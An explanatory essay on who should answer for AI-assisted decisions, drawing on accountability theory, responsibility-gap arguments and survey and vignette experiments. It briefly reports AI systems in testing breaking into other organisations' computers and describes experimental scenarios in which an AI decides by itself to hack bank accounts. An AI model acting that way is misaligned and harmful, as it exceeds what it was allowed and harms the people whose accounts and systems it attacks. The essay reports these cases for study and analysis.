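# Public expectations that a named human answers for AI-assisted decisions, and how they differ between regions

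## What it means for a named person to answer for a decision

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a recommendation, score or draft, and a person has a formal role in the outcome. Public agencies use such systems to process benefit claims, hospitals to read scans, courts to estimate the risk of granting bail, and employers to sift applications. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys of American human-resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for such work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. When an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, many people expect a person to answer for it. That expectation includes several demands, and an arrangement can meet one without meeting the others.

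Take an invented case. Anna Kowal claims a housing benefit. The agency's software reads her wage records, counts one month's pay twice and sets her payment £180 a month too low. Peter Dunn, a benefits officer, has the figure on his screen along with sixty others that morning. He presses a button to confirm it, and a letter goes out with his name at the bottom. Kowal falls behind with her rent and wants somebody to answer for this. She might mean any of four things:

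- that a human decides: Dunn, or someone like him, weighs her file and settles the amount himself;
- that a human reviews on request: a person looks at the file again once she complains;
- that a human explains: somebody can tell her why the figure came out as it did;
- that a human bears the consequences: somebody's pay, job or reputation suffers if the mistake was avoidable.

Any of these can easily be present without the others. Dunn put his name to the payment, so his manager can reprimand him, but he cannot tell Kowal where the figure came from because his screen showed only a total. In harsher cases, the officer becomes a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame for a system he hardly controlled. Suppose instead that the agency opens a telephone line whose staff can explain the calculation step by step but cannot change it. Kowal gets her explanation but is still £180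 short. An appeals desk might correct the sum, even though no human made the original decision and the reviewer, who had no part in the error, faces no consequences for it. Or Dunn might work through every file carefully while the agency sends its letters unsigned and shields its staff from complaints, so that Kowal never learns who made the decision.

Dunn's position has a real parallel in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In December 2014 the tax office sent Joseph Pintarich a letter, over the signature block of a Deputy Commissioner, agreeing to accept $839,115.43, a sum that the letter said included interest. The officer who produced the letter had entered data into a bulk template, had not read the result before it went out, and could not explain how the sentence about interest got in. Pintarich paid on time. The office then maintained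 that it had never decided his request to waive about $335,000 of interest, and two of the three judges agreed. They held that a decision generally requires both a mental process that ends in a conclusion and an outward act, and that nobody had reached a conclusion. The third judge dissented, reasoning that a person can make a decision without explicit mental engagement, or one that does not match their intentions. The majority conceded that the result might look unfair but thought the situation "unlikely to arise very often", a prediction that is less safe for software that drafts correspondence all day than it was for form letters.

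### Bovens's definition of accountability

Much of the research on what answering involves starts from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who gives the account, and a forum, which is entitled to demand it. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Either can be a person or a body. The actor might be Dunn or the agency, and the forum might be a line manager, a journalist, a court, an audit office or parliament. Answerability is the part of this relationship that concerns reasons. Others can ask the answerable person to explain and justify the decision, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats this explanation as the first of three steps, before debate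 and consequences.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences or only explanation and debate. Bovens includes them because, without the possibility of a consequence, even one that never happens, the account giver is only supplying information. But he avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

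By this test, Dunn is accountable to his manager but not to Kowal, who knows his name but has no right to question him. *From Public Accountability to Accountee-Ability*, an accounting research paper, similarly argues that scholars have concentrated on when and how governments give accounts and have paid less attention to whether citizens have the capacity to demand them. Publishing the software's code would not give Kowal that right, since Bovens holds that transparency can help a forum but cannot replace one. An order that officers check every tenth file would be control, which Bovens also distinguishes from accountability because it directs conduct without obliging anyone to give reasons.

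Work on AI has largely kept the definition. *Accountability Capture* (2025), on record-keeping for algorithmic systems, and *LAAF* (2026), on applications of large language models, both build on it. *LAAF* also lists the standards of judgement as a separate element. This is useful in Dunn's case, because unless somebody settled beforehand whether he was supposed to recalculate each payment or only catch absurd figures, a forum can question him but has little basis for judging him.

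### Causing, answering, deserving blame and paying

If a newspaper said that Dunn was "responsible" for the underpayment, readers could take that in several ways. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal responsibility, the duties attached to a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. They suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By that test, the duplicated wage record, the software's failure to spot it and Dunn's click were all causes of the underpayment, so finding a cause does not settle who should answer for it.

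In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), Duff uses the example of a damaged car to show that a person may have to answer for harm without being to blame for it. An owner finds her parked car dented, and a neighbour admits that he drove into it. She should not blame him straight away, but she can expect an explanation and can fault him if he shrugs and walks off. He may have a justification (he swerved to miss a child) or an excuse (his well-maintained steering suddenly failed). Either one averts blame, but by offering it he concedes that the damage was his to answer for. To deny that he had to answer for it at all, he would have to say, for instance, that another person was driving or that an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel.

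Dunn can say that the screen hid the wage records and that the agency gave him a minute per file. If that is true, he is probably not blameworthy, because blame ordinarily requires that people had control over what happened and knew, or could have known, what they were doing. He still had to give that explanation. Duff describes moral answerability as typically strict, meaning that people must account even for harm they cause by innocent accident. British drug law has a formal version of this. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the prosecution need only prove that the accused had a controlled drug, and the accused must then prove that he had no reason to suspect what it was. A person can therefore have to answer for something without being punished for it. If everyone in the chain has as good an answer as Dunn, the case is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where harm occurs through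 a machine and no human meets the usual conditions for blame.

Liability, in the sense of a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, can exist without personal fault. Duff, who also uses the word for moral blame, gives the example of an English water-pollution offence, which a person commits even if he could not reasonably have known that he was polluting anything. In the invented case, the agency may owe Kowal her arrears even if no one there was careless. Whether liability requires causation is less settled. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for legal liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI, allows that a party can bear vicarious responsibility for harm it did not help cause.

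Ordinary people also make some of these distinctions. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima and colleagues studied reactions to AI in bail decisions. Participants ascribed tasks, authority, power and obligation more to humans than to AI systems, but ascribed causal responsibility, blame, praise and liability to both to a similar degree. A questionnaire that mentions only "responsibility" could produce either pattern.

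### From a named individual down to the machine

The demand that somebody answer for a decision also doesn't specify who. The candidates fall into five levels. The highest is a named human, such as Peter Dunn. Next is the role-holder, such as "the officer on duty", whoever that was at the time. Third is the office, a post that continues when its occupant changes, such as that of the Deputy Commissioner, whose signature block appeared on Pintarich's letter although another man typed it. Fourth is an organisation, here the benefits agency or the firm that sold it the software. The lowest is the AI system itself.

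Organisations are often the practical choice to answer for a decision. They do not retire or move to another department, and a court that turns to the agency need not work out which official did what. They are also legal persons and, on the prevailing philosophical view, moral agents. According to Porter and colleagues, AI systems are neither, because no legal system recognises them as persons and they cannot choose to act differently. Software could partly explain Kowal's figure by printing out reasons for it, but it cannot have any obligation to her.

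In large organisations it can be hard to tell who should answer for a decision. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands", in which a policy passes through so many committees and desks that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a unit, the person at the top, any member for the whole, or each member for their own share, but each approach has drawbacks.

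Suppose Kowal appeals to a panel of three, which relies on the software's figure and rejects her appeal by two votes to one. Holding every member to account for the whole ruling would include the one who voted in her favor. Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern intuitions about guilt, except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Judging members by their own contributions is fairer, but it requires a record of how each one voted. If the panel publishes only a joint ruling, Kowal knows the members' names but can't tell who voted against her, so in practice only the panel as a body answers to her.

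In a Westminster system, the minister answers to parliament for the decision in Kowal's case even though she never saw the file, and parliament can call for her resignation. She is a named human who can face consequences, but she decided nothing in this case and can explain it only from a briefing. Her officials answer to their own superiors, out of public view. Parliament therefore has one person who cannot pass the question to someone else, but this does rather little for Kowal, because the minister answers to parliament and not to Kowal.

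Suppose a hospital's policy tells staff to discharge any patient whom a risk score rates as safe, a doctor complies, and the patient collapses at home. Medical disciplinary tribunals examine how far the individual physician's conduct met professional standards, so the doctor answers by name. "I followed the policy" is an answer in Duff's sense, but whether it excuses her depends on what those standards required of someone who had doubts about the score. The hospital may also have to answer for the policy. Porter and colleagues would also ask whether the doctor's role was reasonable, meaning that she could realistically carry it out and that it did not conflict with her other duties. A rule of automatic discharge might well conflict with them.

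### What polls and experiments can measure

After reports that AI systems in internal testing had broken into other organisations' computers, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility, and 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. This shows whom people hold most responsible for one kind of incident, but not whether the 56% would accept an explanation from a company spokesman, because respondents had to pick a single party. Overall figures can also hide the views of the people most affected. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) had Americans choose between public servants and a faster, less accurate AI program for welfare decisions. Benefit claimants, about a fifth of the sample, were on average 5.9 points less willing than other people,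 on a 100-point scale, to let the AI decide.

In a vignette experiment published in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom short invented descriptions of tax, welfare and bail administration. Each description featured, at random, human officials, AI and its benefits, or AI and its benefits plus a paragraph on a particular risk. Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also increased people's sense of having lost control. When the added paragraph explained how hard AI decisions are to contest, that sense averaged 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 for human officials. One survey item behind this score concerned "anonymous forces" making the decisions that affect one's life. This is close to wanting a named person to answer, but it measures a feeling about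 government rather than a view on who should answer. In three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China, *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) found that accountability mattered most to a decision's legitimacy when the decision caused citizens a loss.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, which shows how they trade one feature against another. Wang and colleagues had 1,919 American job seekers make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. Compared with AI deciding alone, a human decision after an AI suggestion raised the probability of choosing a system by about 29 percentage points. Human re-review after a rejection added about 16 points and a meaningful explanation about 13. The experiment therefore gives separate weights for three of Kowal's four wants. It did not measure the fourth, that somebody bear the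 consequences, because no feature specified who would suffer for a wrongful rejection. The weights are averages over hypothetical choices and do not show what a majority prefers. The re-review was also free to applicants, and participants were not told how well it worked.

The wording of a survey question needs as much care as the method. "AI should stay under human control" concerns power over the system, and a ministry that can switch the software off might satisfy it. "A human in the loop" means that a person must approve, or can change, an AI output before it takes effect, as was the case with Dunn. A human "final say" means that a person, not the AI system, makes the last decision, and Dunn's click might count as that too. "A named person answers" requires an identifiable individual who must give reasons to somebody entitled to hear them. No known multinational survey includes a direct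 question about this. The seven-country conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, dealt instead with regulatory choices between innovation and safety and between public oversight and self-regulation.

Translation also makes comparison harder. Bovens notes that French, Portuguese, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility". Even in English the word has two meanings. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. If more people in one country than in another tell a pollster that AI should be "accountable",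 the gap may partly reflect how the word was translated or understood.

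## Why people want a person to answer, and the objections

Even a perfectly translated survey question would not show why people want a person to answer, and that reason determines what would satisfy them. Pope Leo XIV gave two reasons when he spoke to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". The English wording comes from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, a Catholic World News report.

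His premise was that machines are tools and not persons. Quoting his encyclical of that May, *Magnifica humanitas* (Holy See, 2026), he said that AI systems do not know from within what responsibility means. He was less specific about which humans should be responsible. AFP, in its Japanese-language report (2026), took him to mean the system's developers, but he does not single them out in the official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He asked for institutions with independent supervision and clear mechanisms of responsibility, so that people can examine and challenge decisions and obtain remedies. A well-run public body could provide all of this without naming a responsible person.

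Academic writers have developed both of his worries, that nobody will be to blame and that injured people will have nowhere to seek redress. They also argue that having a person answer shows respect for the people a decision affects, and that officials take more care when they expect to be questioned.

### Blame needs someone who deserves it

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that some machines leave nobody to blame. His reasoning has four steps:

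1. People ordinarily hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does.
2. This is fair only if the manufacturer or operator can predict how the machine will behave.
3. Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted, even in principle.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for harm that results from such behaviour.

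Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war and reached a stricter conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. The programmers can say that they built the weapon to make its own choices, and the commander can say that he ordered its use but did not control whom it attacked. Trying the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow argues that a just war requires that somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Since nobody can be in this case, he thinks it is unethical to deploy such weapons.

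In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher starts from psychological research suggesting that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Many philosophers think they are right to. Danaher argues that as robots take over more work, they will cause more of the harm, but they are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment. People will then be eager to punish somebody and find nobody suitable, which he calls a retribution gap. Something like this may have happened near Phoenix after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. People threw rocks at other self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

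One objection to these arguments is that the machines are not independent enough to open a responsibility gap. Danaher discusses this possibility in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a commentary on work by a scholar named Jain. On a strong definition, an autonomous robot acts for its own internal reasons and in light of its own experience. The benefit software that underpaid Anna Kowal did neither, and somebody either wrote its faulty rule or failed to test it. Even when a system learns, its developers usually know that it will make some errors, though not which ones, and they can answer for releasing it anyway.

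Another reply is that someone can take responsibility even though nobody is at fault. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do. A minister could make a similar promise about benefit software. Strict liability applies a similar idea to compensation, since the agency would have to pay Kowal without proof of fault.

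Danaher replies that the retribution gap is much harder to close than the gaps earlier writers discussed. Compensation does not satisfy the wish to punish. A general who volunteers to answer for a weapon may resign when it kills the wrong people, but if he deployed it carefully, he has done nothing to deserve punishment. His resignation would be a sacrifice, which some victims might accept.

People's wish to blame someone shows that they will be uncomfortable when nobody is guilty, but not that a court or employer should find a culprit. Retributive philosophers hold that punishment has to be deserved, so on their view the absence of a guilty person is a reason to punish nobody. Still, if the law ignores the wish for a culprit for long enough, people may lose respect for the law or turn on whoever is nearest, including an operator who had little control.

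The argument from blame supports the demand that a human bear the consequences, but only where that human did something wrong. For compensation, an answerable organisation is enough and is usually better able to pay. Retribution gives a stronger reason to hold an individual answerable, and philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can deserve blame at all. Experiments can test whether the public is content to blame an organisation. Neither compensation nor retribution gives an agency a reason to print Peter Dunn's name under a payment that he had no real chance to check. If anything, the argument is a reason to give him that chance, so that a forum can fairly judge his conduct when a payment goes badly wrong.

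### Respect and the right to be heard

Kowal might object to how the agency treated her even if it had paid her the right amount. On this view, the agency respects her only if she can give her side and hear reasons for the result. For that she needs someone who understands what she says, including circumstances the form doesn't cover, and who has the power to reconsider. If only a human can do this, then a human owes her a hearing.

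In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq sets out several versions of this argument before rejecting them. One comes from Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the opportunity denies their self-worth. Another comes from Frederick Schauer, who describes giving reasons as a way of showing respect and opening a conversation. Some advocates now want international law to recognise a human right to a human decision, and Shany (2023) examines their justifications. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They think writers who want to replace flawed humans with machines overlook these considerations.

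A right to a human decision is trivial if any human involvement satisfies it. Huq points out that people design every machine-learning system and choose its training data, so no present system decides entirely by itself. He concludes that the right has meaning only if it requires human judgement after the system has classified a particular person. Under that reading, somebody would have to review Kowal's payment, but an officer would not have to calculate it from scratch.

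Huq doubts that a human hearing is reliably more respectful than an automated one. In systems that process large numbers of people, such as welfare offices and criminal courts, the claimant may meet an official who judges her within minutes. She has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may be prejudiced against her or dislike her. Some claimants might prefer a machine that does not judge them. Huq mentions users of Woebot, an automated therapist, who found it easier to talk to for this reason, and suggests that people on welfare, who are often stigmatised, might feel the same.

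A plan in Nevada is a good example of the hurried official. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how AI would read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling. A human referee would review the recommendation and, if satisfied, sign it. The stated aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee would formally make the decision, but would have very little time to consider what the claimant said or notice anything the software had missed.

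A human is not necessarily better at explaining a decision, either. Huq argues that other people's minds are about as opaque as machine-learning systems, and that officials often cannot say how they reached a conclusion. When the calculation is complex, a second program may explain it better than a clerk. Huq suspects that a claimant who still insists on a human after receiving a fair result and a clear explanation is expressing little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. Cary Coglianese also suggests, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, that the public preference for human decisions may fade.

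Huq also thinks that adding a human can make decisions worse. He cites studies in which probation officers overrode statistical predictions of reoffending and made them less accurate overall. He treats the American federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm, and notes that after the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to follow them in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint in Michigan abandoned a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes, returned to human judgement, and found far fewer of them.

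Huq argues that limiting review to people who lose does not remove the problem. He imagines that the system wrongly refused some appellants and rightly refused others, who still hope to persuade a reviewer. The reviewer cannot tell the two groups apart without effort. Wealthier and better-informed people are also more likely to appeal, so the corrections may not go to those who need them most. And where the law makes only certain facts relevant, much of what a claimant wants to say cannot affect the result. She may be hoping for mercy, but Huq observes that nobody has a right to it.

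Huq's evidence on overrides is a good reason not to let officials adjust risk scores on instinct. It is less relevant to Kowal, who wants to show a reviewer a payslip proving that the software counted the same month twice. The reviewer can easily check her claim without predicting anything. Huq's suggestion that machines may spare people humiliation is plausible, but he calls his examples "suggestive rather than conclusive" and does not measure anyone's experience. A rushed hearing is also a weak standard of comparison, because the agency could give its reviewers more time.

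Huq admits he cannot fully answer one form of the argument. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan links the law's moral claim on a citizen's allegiance with her chance to take part as a responsible equal. Accuracy figures will not persuade someone who holds as a basic principle that the state is legitimate only when it lets people participate personally in decisions about them. Huq does not find the principle compelling, and this seems to be the real disagreement. When a system wrongly refuses someone, Huq asks whether the system was flawed, since even a sound one will make some mistakes. A defender of the right to a hearing thinks the agency owes something to the person whose case it is deciding, however well it treats everyone else.

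The assumption that only a human can understand a claimant's reasons has become harder to defend. In 2020, Huq himself considered machines unsuited to decisions with a moral element, then or in the foreseeable future. But software can now read a transcript and draft a reasoned ruling, as the Nevada plan shows. The case for a human listener therefore has to rest more on the listener's position than on ability. An official has duties to the claimant and can be at fault for ignoring her, whereas software has no obligations to anyone. Whether this difference makes a human hearing worth its costs is a moral question that better software will not settle.

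Some lawyers have tried to keep the aim of human decisions without requiring a human to decide. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the purposes of this right in European data-protection law, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He wants other legal mechanisms to support human agency. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside general regulation of the systems.

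The argument from respect therefore most strongly supports explanation and human review on request. It supports having a human make the original decision mainly where that decision calls for moral judgement, such as whether a parent's reasons for missing an appointment were good enough. A person has to hear Kowal on the organisation's behalf, but any competent reviewer with authority to change the result would do. The reviewer need not be Dunn, and Kowal need not know the reviewer's name, although she might reasonably resent having to describe her finances to someone anonymous.

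### Whether expecting questions makes people more careful

Employers and regulators often want a person to be responsible for a practical reason. They assume that someone who expects to explain a decision will check it more carefully, and that more careful checking will produce better decisions. Both assumptions can be tested. If they are right, assigning a person to each decision could be worthwhile even if nobody ever complained.

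Psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and found that it can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or increase it. People are most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience. The best results come when they do not know the audience's views, and when the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and is interested in how they reached the judgement.

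When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move towards its opinion because that is the easiest position to defend. When they learn that they must justify a decision only after committing to it, they look for arguments in its favour, which is the defensiveness that critics of accountability have in mind. Dunn might react this way if Kowal's complaint was the first he heard of any duty to explain. He would have more reason to show that the payment was defensible than to find out whether it was correct.

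Accountability also does not supply missing knowledge, so a clerk who has never learnt to interpret a probability will still be unable to do so. He may even do worse, because people who expect to justify their decisions sometimes give weight to irrelevant information to avoid seeming to have ignored anything. Lerner (2003), again with Tetlock, proposed a framework of several factors for predicting which effect accountability will have. Hall (2015) also describes a "dark side" of accountability, citing studies that link it to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

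Much of this evidence comes from laboratories, where participants often answer to an experimenter they will never meet again. Workplaces are different. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and found that accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the groups they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An officer who uses AI has a similar audience if his managers chose the software and expect it to save time, because he knows what they would like him to conclude.

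The Nevada plan shows how an accountability rule can encourage the wrong behaviour. A referee who agreed with the software would sign and issue the ruling, but if she disagreed and revised it, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. The department may only have wanted to find faults in the software, but because only disagreement would bring extra attention, a busy referee would have a reason to agree. An auditor could remove that difference by examining a random sample of both kinds of ruling and asking the referee what she had checked in each case.

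Such an auditor would judge the referee's process as well as whether the ruling was right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter on how managers evaluate employees, covers psychological research on the benefits of this approach and notes blind spots in that research. One risk is that people learn to document the required steps without thinking about them. Dunn, for example, could tick "wage records checked" sixty times in a morning. But a manager who looked only at outcomes might punish him for an error that even a careful officer could not have caught, and praise him for a lucky guess.

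So a duty to answer can improve decisions, but only if the officer knows about it beforehand, faces questions about more than his disagreements with the software, and has the time and information to do better. Lerner and Tetlock described these conditions decades before current AI systems, so applying them to an officer reading a machine's recommendation is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one, because the pressure to adopt the position that is easiest to defend is the same whether a colleague or a computer suggested it.

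The argument supports making a human explain the decision and face possible consequences. That person must know the decision can be traced to him, but an internal record is enough for that. The agency need not give Dunn's name to Kowal, and publishing it could make Dunn more defensive if he expected angry letters. Organisations also respond to incentives, so an agency that has to pay for each error has a reason to repair the software, which Dunn cannot do however careful he is.

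### A place to take a complaint

Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, lost the chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check, which had collected information from the web, wrongly flagged her. Huq, who retells the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, notes that the mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. Someone in Taylor's position needs somewhere to live, so reaching a person who can correct the record is more urgent than assigning blame or improving incentives.

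A name seems useful because an injured person cannot get a remedy until she finds somebody who has to respond. Large organisations can make this difficult. A benefits office might refer her to the software supplier, which says it only provides a score, without anyone refusing her outright. If a letter names a person whose job is to deal with her case, she knows whom to contact and can tell when that person has failed to reply. This is the practical side of the Pope's remark about a faceless entity.

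An individual official, however, usually lacks the money to compensate a claimant and the authority to change the system. Dunn cannot pay Kowal's arrears from his salary or rewrite the software. If the agency corrects the double-counting, it can also repay claimants who never noticed the error. Huq argues more generally that handling complaints one at a time can preserve a bad system and delay its repair. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that at least avoids flawed training data and meets common industry standards. Audits could enforce those standards without relying on the people harmed by errors to find and report them.

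A name on a letter also does not guarantee that anyone has to stand by it. Joseph Pintarich's letter from the Australian tax office carried a person's name, but the office did not have to honour what it said.

Individual complaints are still necessary when the whole system needs repair. Taylor cannot learn from an audit that finds a 2% error rate whether her own case is one of the errors. Even Huq accepts that individual review might help to diagnose faults in the system, alongside audits. If forty claimants report that the agency counted a month twice, the agency can learn of a fault that its own tests may have missed. But somebody has to read the complaints together, and a caseworker who corrects each payment without reporting the error may hide the pattern.

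Redress is a reason to offer human review on request and compensation where the error caused a loss. It is also a reason to offer an explanation, because Kowal cannot easily challenge a figure without knowing how the agency reached it. The organisation should be responsible for paying compensation and repairing the software. A named contact helps if that person must reply by a set date and can reopen the file or send it to someone who can. The contact need not be the officer who made the mistake. The agency should assign these duties to a post, because Kowal's case may well outlast the current holder's time in the job, and print that holder's name on the letter.

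## Whom people hold responsible: the person, the machine or the organisation

Even if there are good reasons for a person to answer for a decision, the public may not look for a person when something goes wrong. Researchers have measured whom people hold responsible mostly in two ways. Psychologists describe an invented error and ask people to judge a human against a machine, while pollsters ask which of several parties is most responsible. The experiments can make people look keen to blame an individual, and the polls a company, partly because people can only pick from the parties a question offers them.

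### Who chose the harmful step

Suppose a bank pairs a loan officer with an AI system, and an audit finds that the pair has been discriminating against applicants, but nobody can tell which of the two caused it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people judged cases like this. Some participants read about a human working with an AI system, and others about two humans. All participants then divided responsibility within the pair on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant more responsibility for the human (or, in the all-human pairs, for the first human).

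People gave the human a larger share of the responsibility whenever the partner was an AI rather than another person. In one experiment, 602 people judged an employee they did not know. They gave the employee a score of about 65 when the partner was an AI and between 51 and 54 when it was a human colleague. The scores were similar whether the team had falsified clients' financial details or only put the wrong numbers on their files. Participants who imagined being on the team in a discrimination case also gave themselves a higher score with an AI partner (55.6) than with a human one (45.3). This is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves, and many distrust algorithms.

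Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see the human as the one who was free to act differently. Participants rated the human as more autonomous than the AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind they saw in the partner did not account for it. The evidence is weaker for this explanation than for the effect itself, because the experimenters never varied autonomy and measured it only after participants had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just blamed the employee might have called him free to be consistent. The researchers also did not preregister the studies (commit to an analysis plan beforehand), and every scenario was about bank loans.

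The scale was also limited to the two partners. Participants could not choose the bank, which had put the pair together, or the software supplier. A score of 65 means that they held the employee more responsible than the AI, but they might have held the bank more responsible than either. In the first experiment, where people judged themselves, those with an AI partner gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility, with an average score of 47.8.

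People judge differently when they know who did what. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a user, an AI system and an attack on bank accounts that cost people money. In the basic version, the user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking. In other versions the user orders the hacking, or the AI sets its own goal as well as the method, or the roles are reversed and the AI instructs a human. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one did not force them to excuse the other. These were the average ratings of blame:

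| What happened | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

People mostly blamed the party that chose to hack when the other had asked only for money. When both knew about the hacking, people blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the order or obeyed it. A human who obeyed an order to hack got a blame score of 87, compared with 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human could have refused but see an AI as bound by its instructions. That is plausible, but blame can't simply rise with perceived freedom, because an AI that invented its own goal got no more blame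 than one that chose only the method.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, covering automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People put more blame on whichever party had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that party was human or machine. In the third study, more blame for one party meant less for the other. The humans and machines in these studies acted independently, so neither could be excused for following instructions. This may explain some of the disagreement with the hacking experiments, but not all of it, because in those experiments a human who chose to hack still scored 94 and an AI that made the same choice scored 74.

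The loan and hacking results are easier to reconcile. People tend to assume that the human made the harmful choice when nothing shows who did, but they shift most of the blame to the machine when a description says that it made the choice. Anna Kowal at first knows only that Peter Dunn and some software handled her file, so she would probably lean towards blaming Dunn. She would probably blame him less if she then learnt that the software had counted a month's pay twice and that his screen showed only a total. This is a guess from banking cases, since nobody ran these experiments on benefit claimants, but it suggests that what an agency discloses about an error could matter a great deal to the official whose name is on the letter.

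### What people hold a machine responsible for

A finding that people blame machines is easy to overinterpret. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima and colleagues ran two surveys of about 200 Americans each. Each participant saw eight cases, drawn from 100 real defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS had scored. In the first survey, an AI program advised the judge in half of the cases and a human adviser did so in the other half. In the second, the AI or the human made the bail decision alone. Participants rated their agreement with statements expressing eight meanings of responsibility, including having the task, having the authority, owing a justification, causing the result, deserving blame and owing compensation.

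People blamed the AI about as much as the human, but blamed neither very much. Blame and liability drew the least agreement of all eight meanings. The researchers suggest that liability may have scored low because people thought the court or the government should compensate a wrongly jailed defendant, and neither was among the parties they could rate. Participants were also not asked to rate the judge who had followed the advice. The surveys compared a human and a machine in the same job, so they cannot show whether a judge escapes blame by relying on software.

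Participants agreed most strongly, for humans and machines alike, that whoever advised or decided should justify the advice or decision. They expected this slightly less of an AI adviser than of a human one, by about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale, and there was no reliable difference when the AI decided alone. Participants strongly wanted reasons, then, but did not seem to need a human to give them. Software that gives an adequate explanation might satisfy many of these people.

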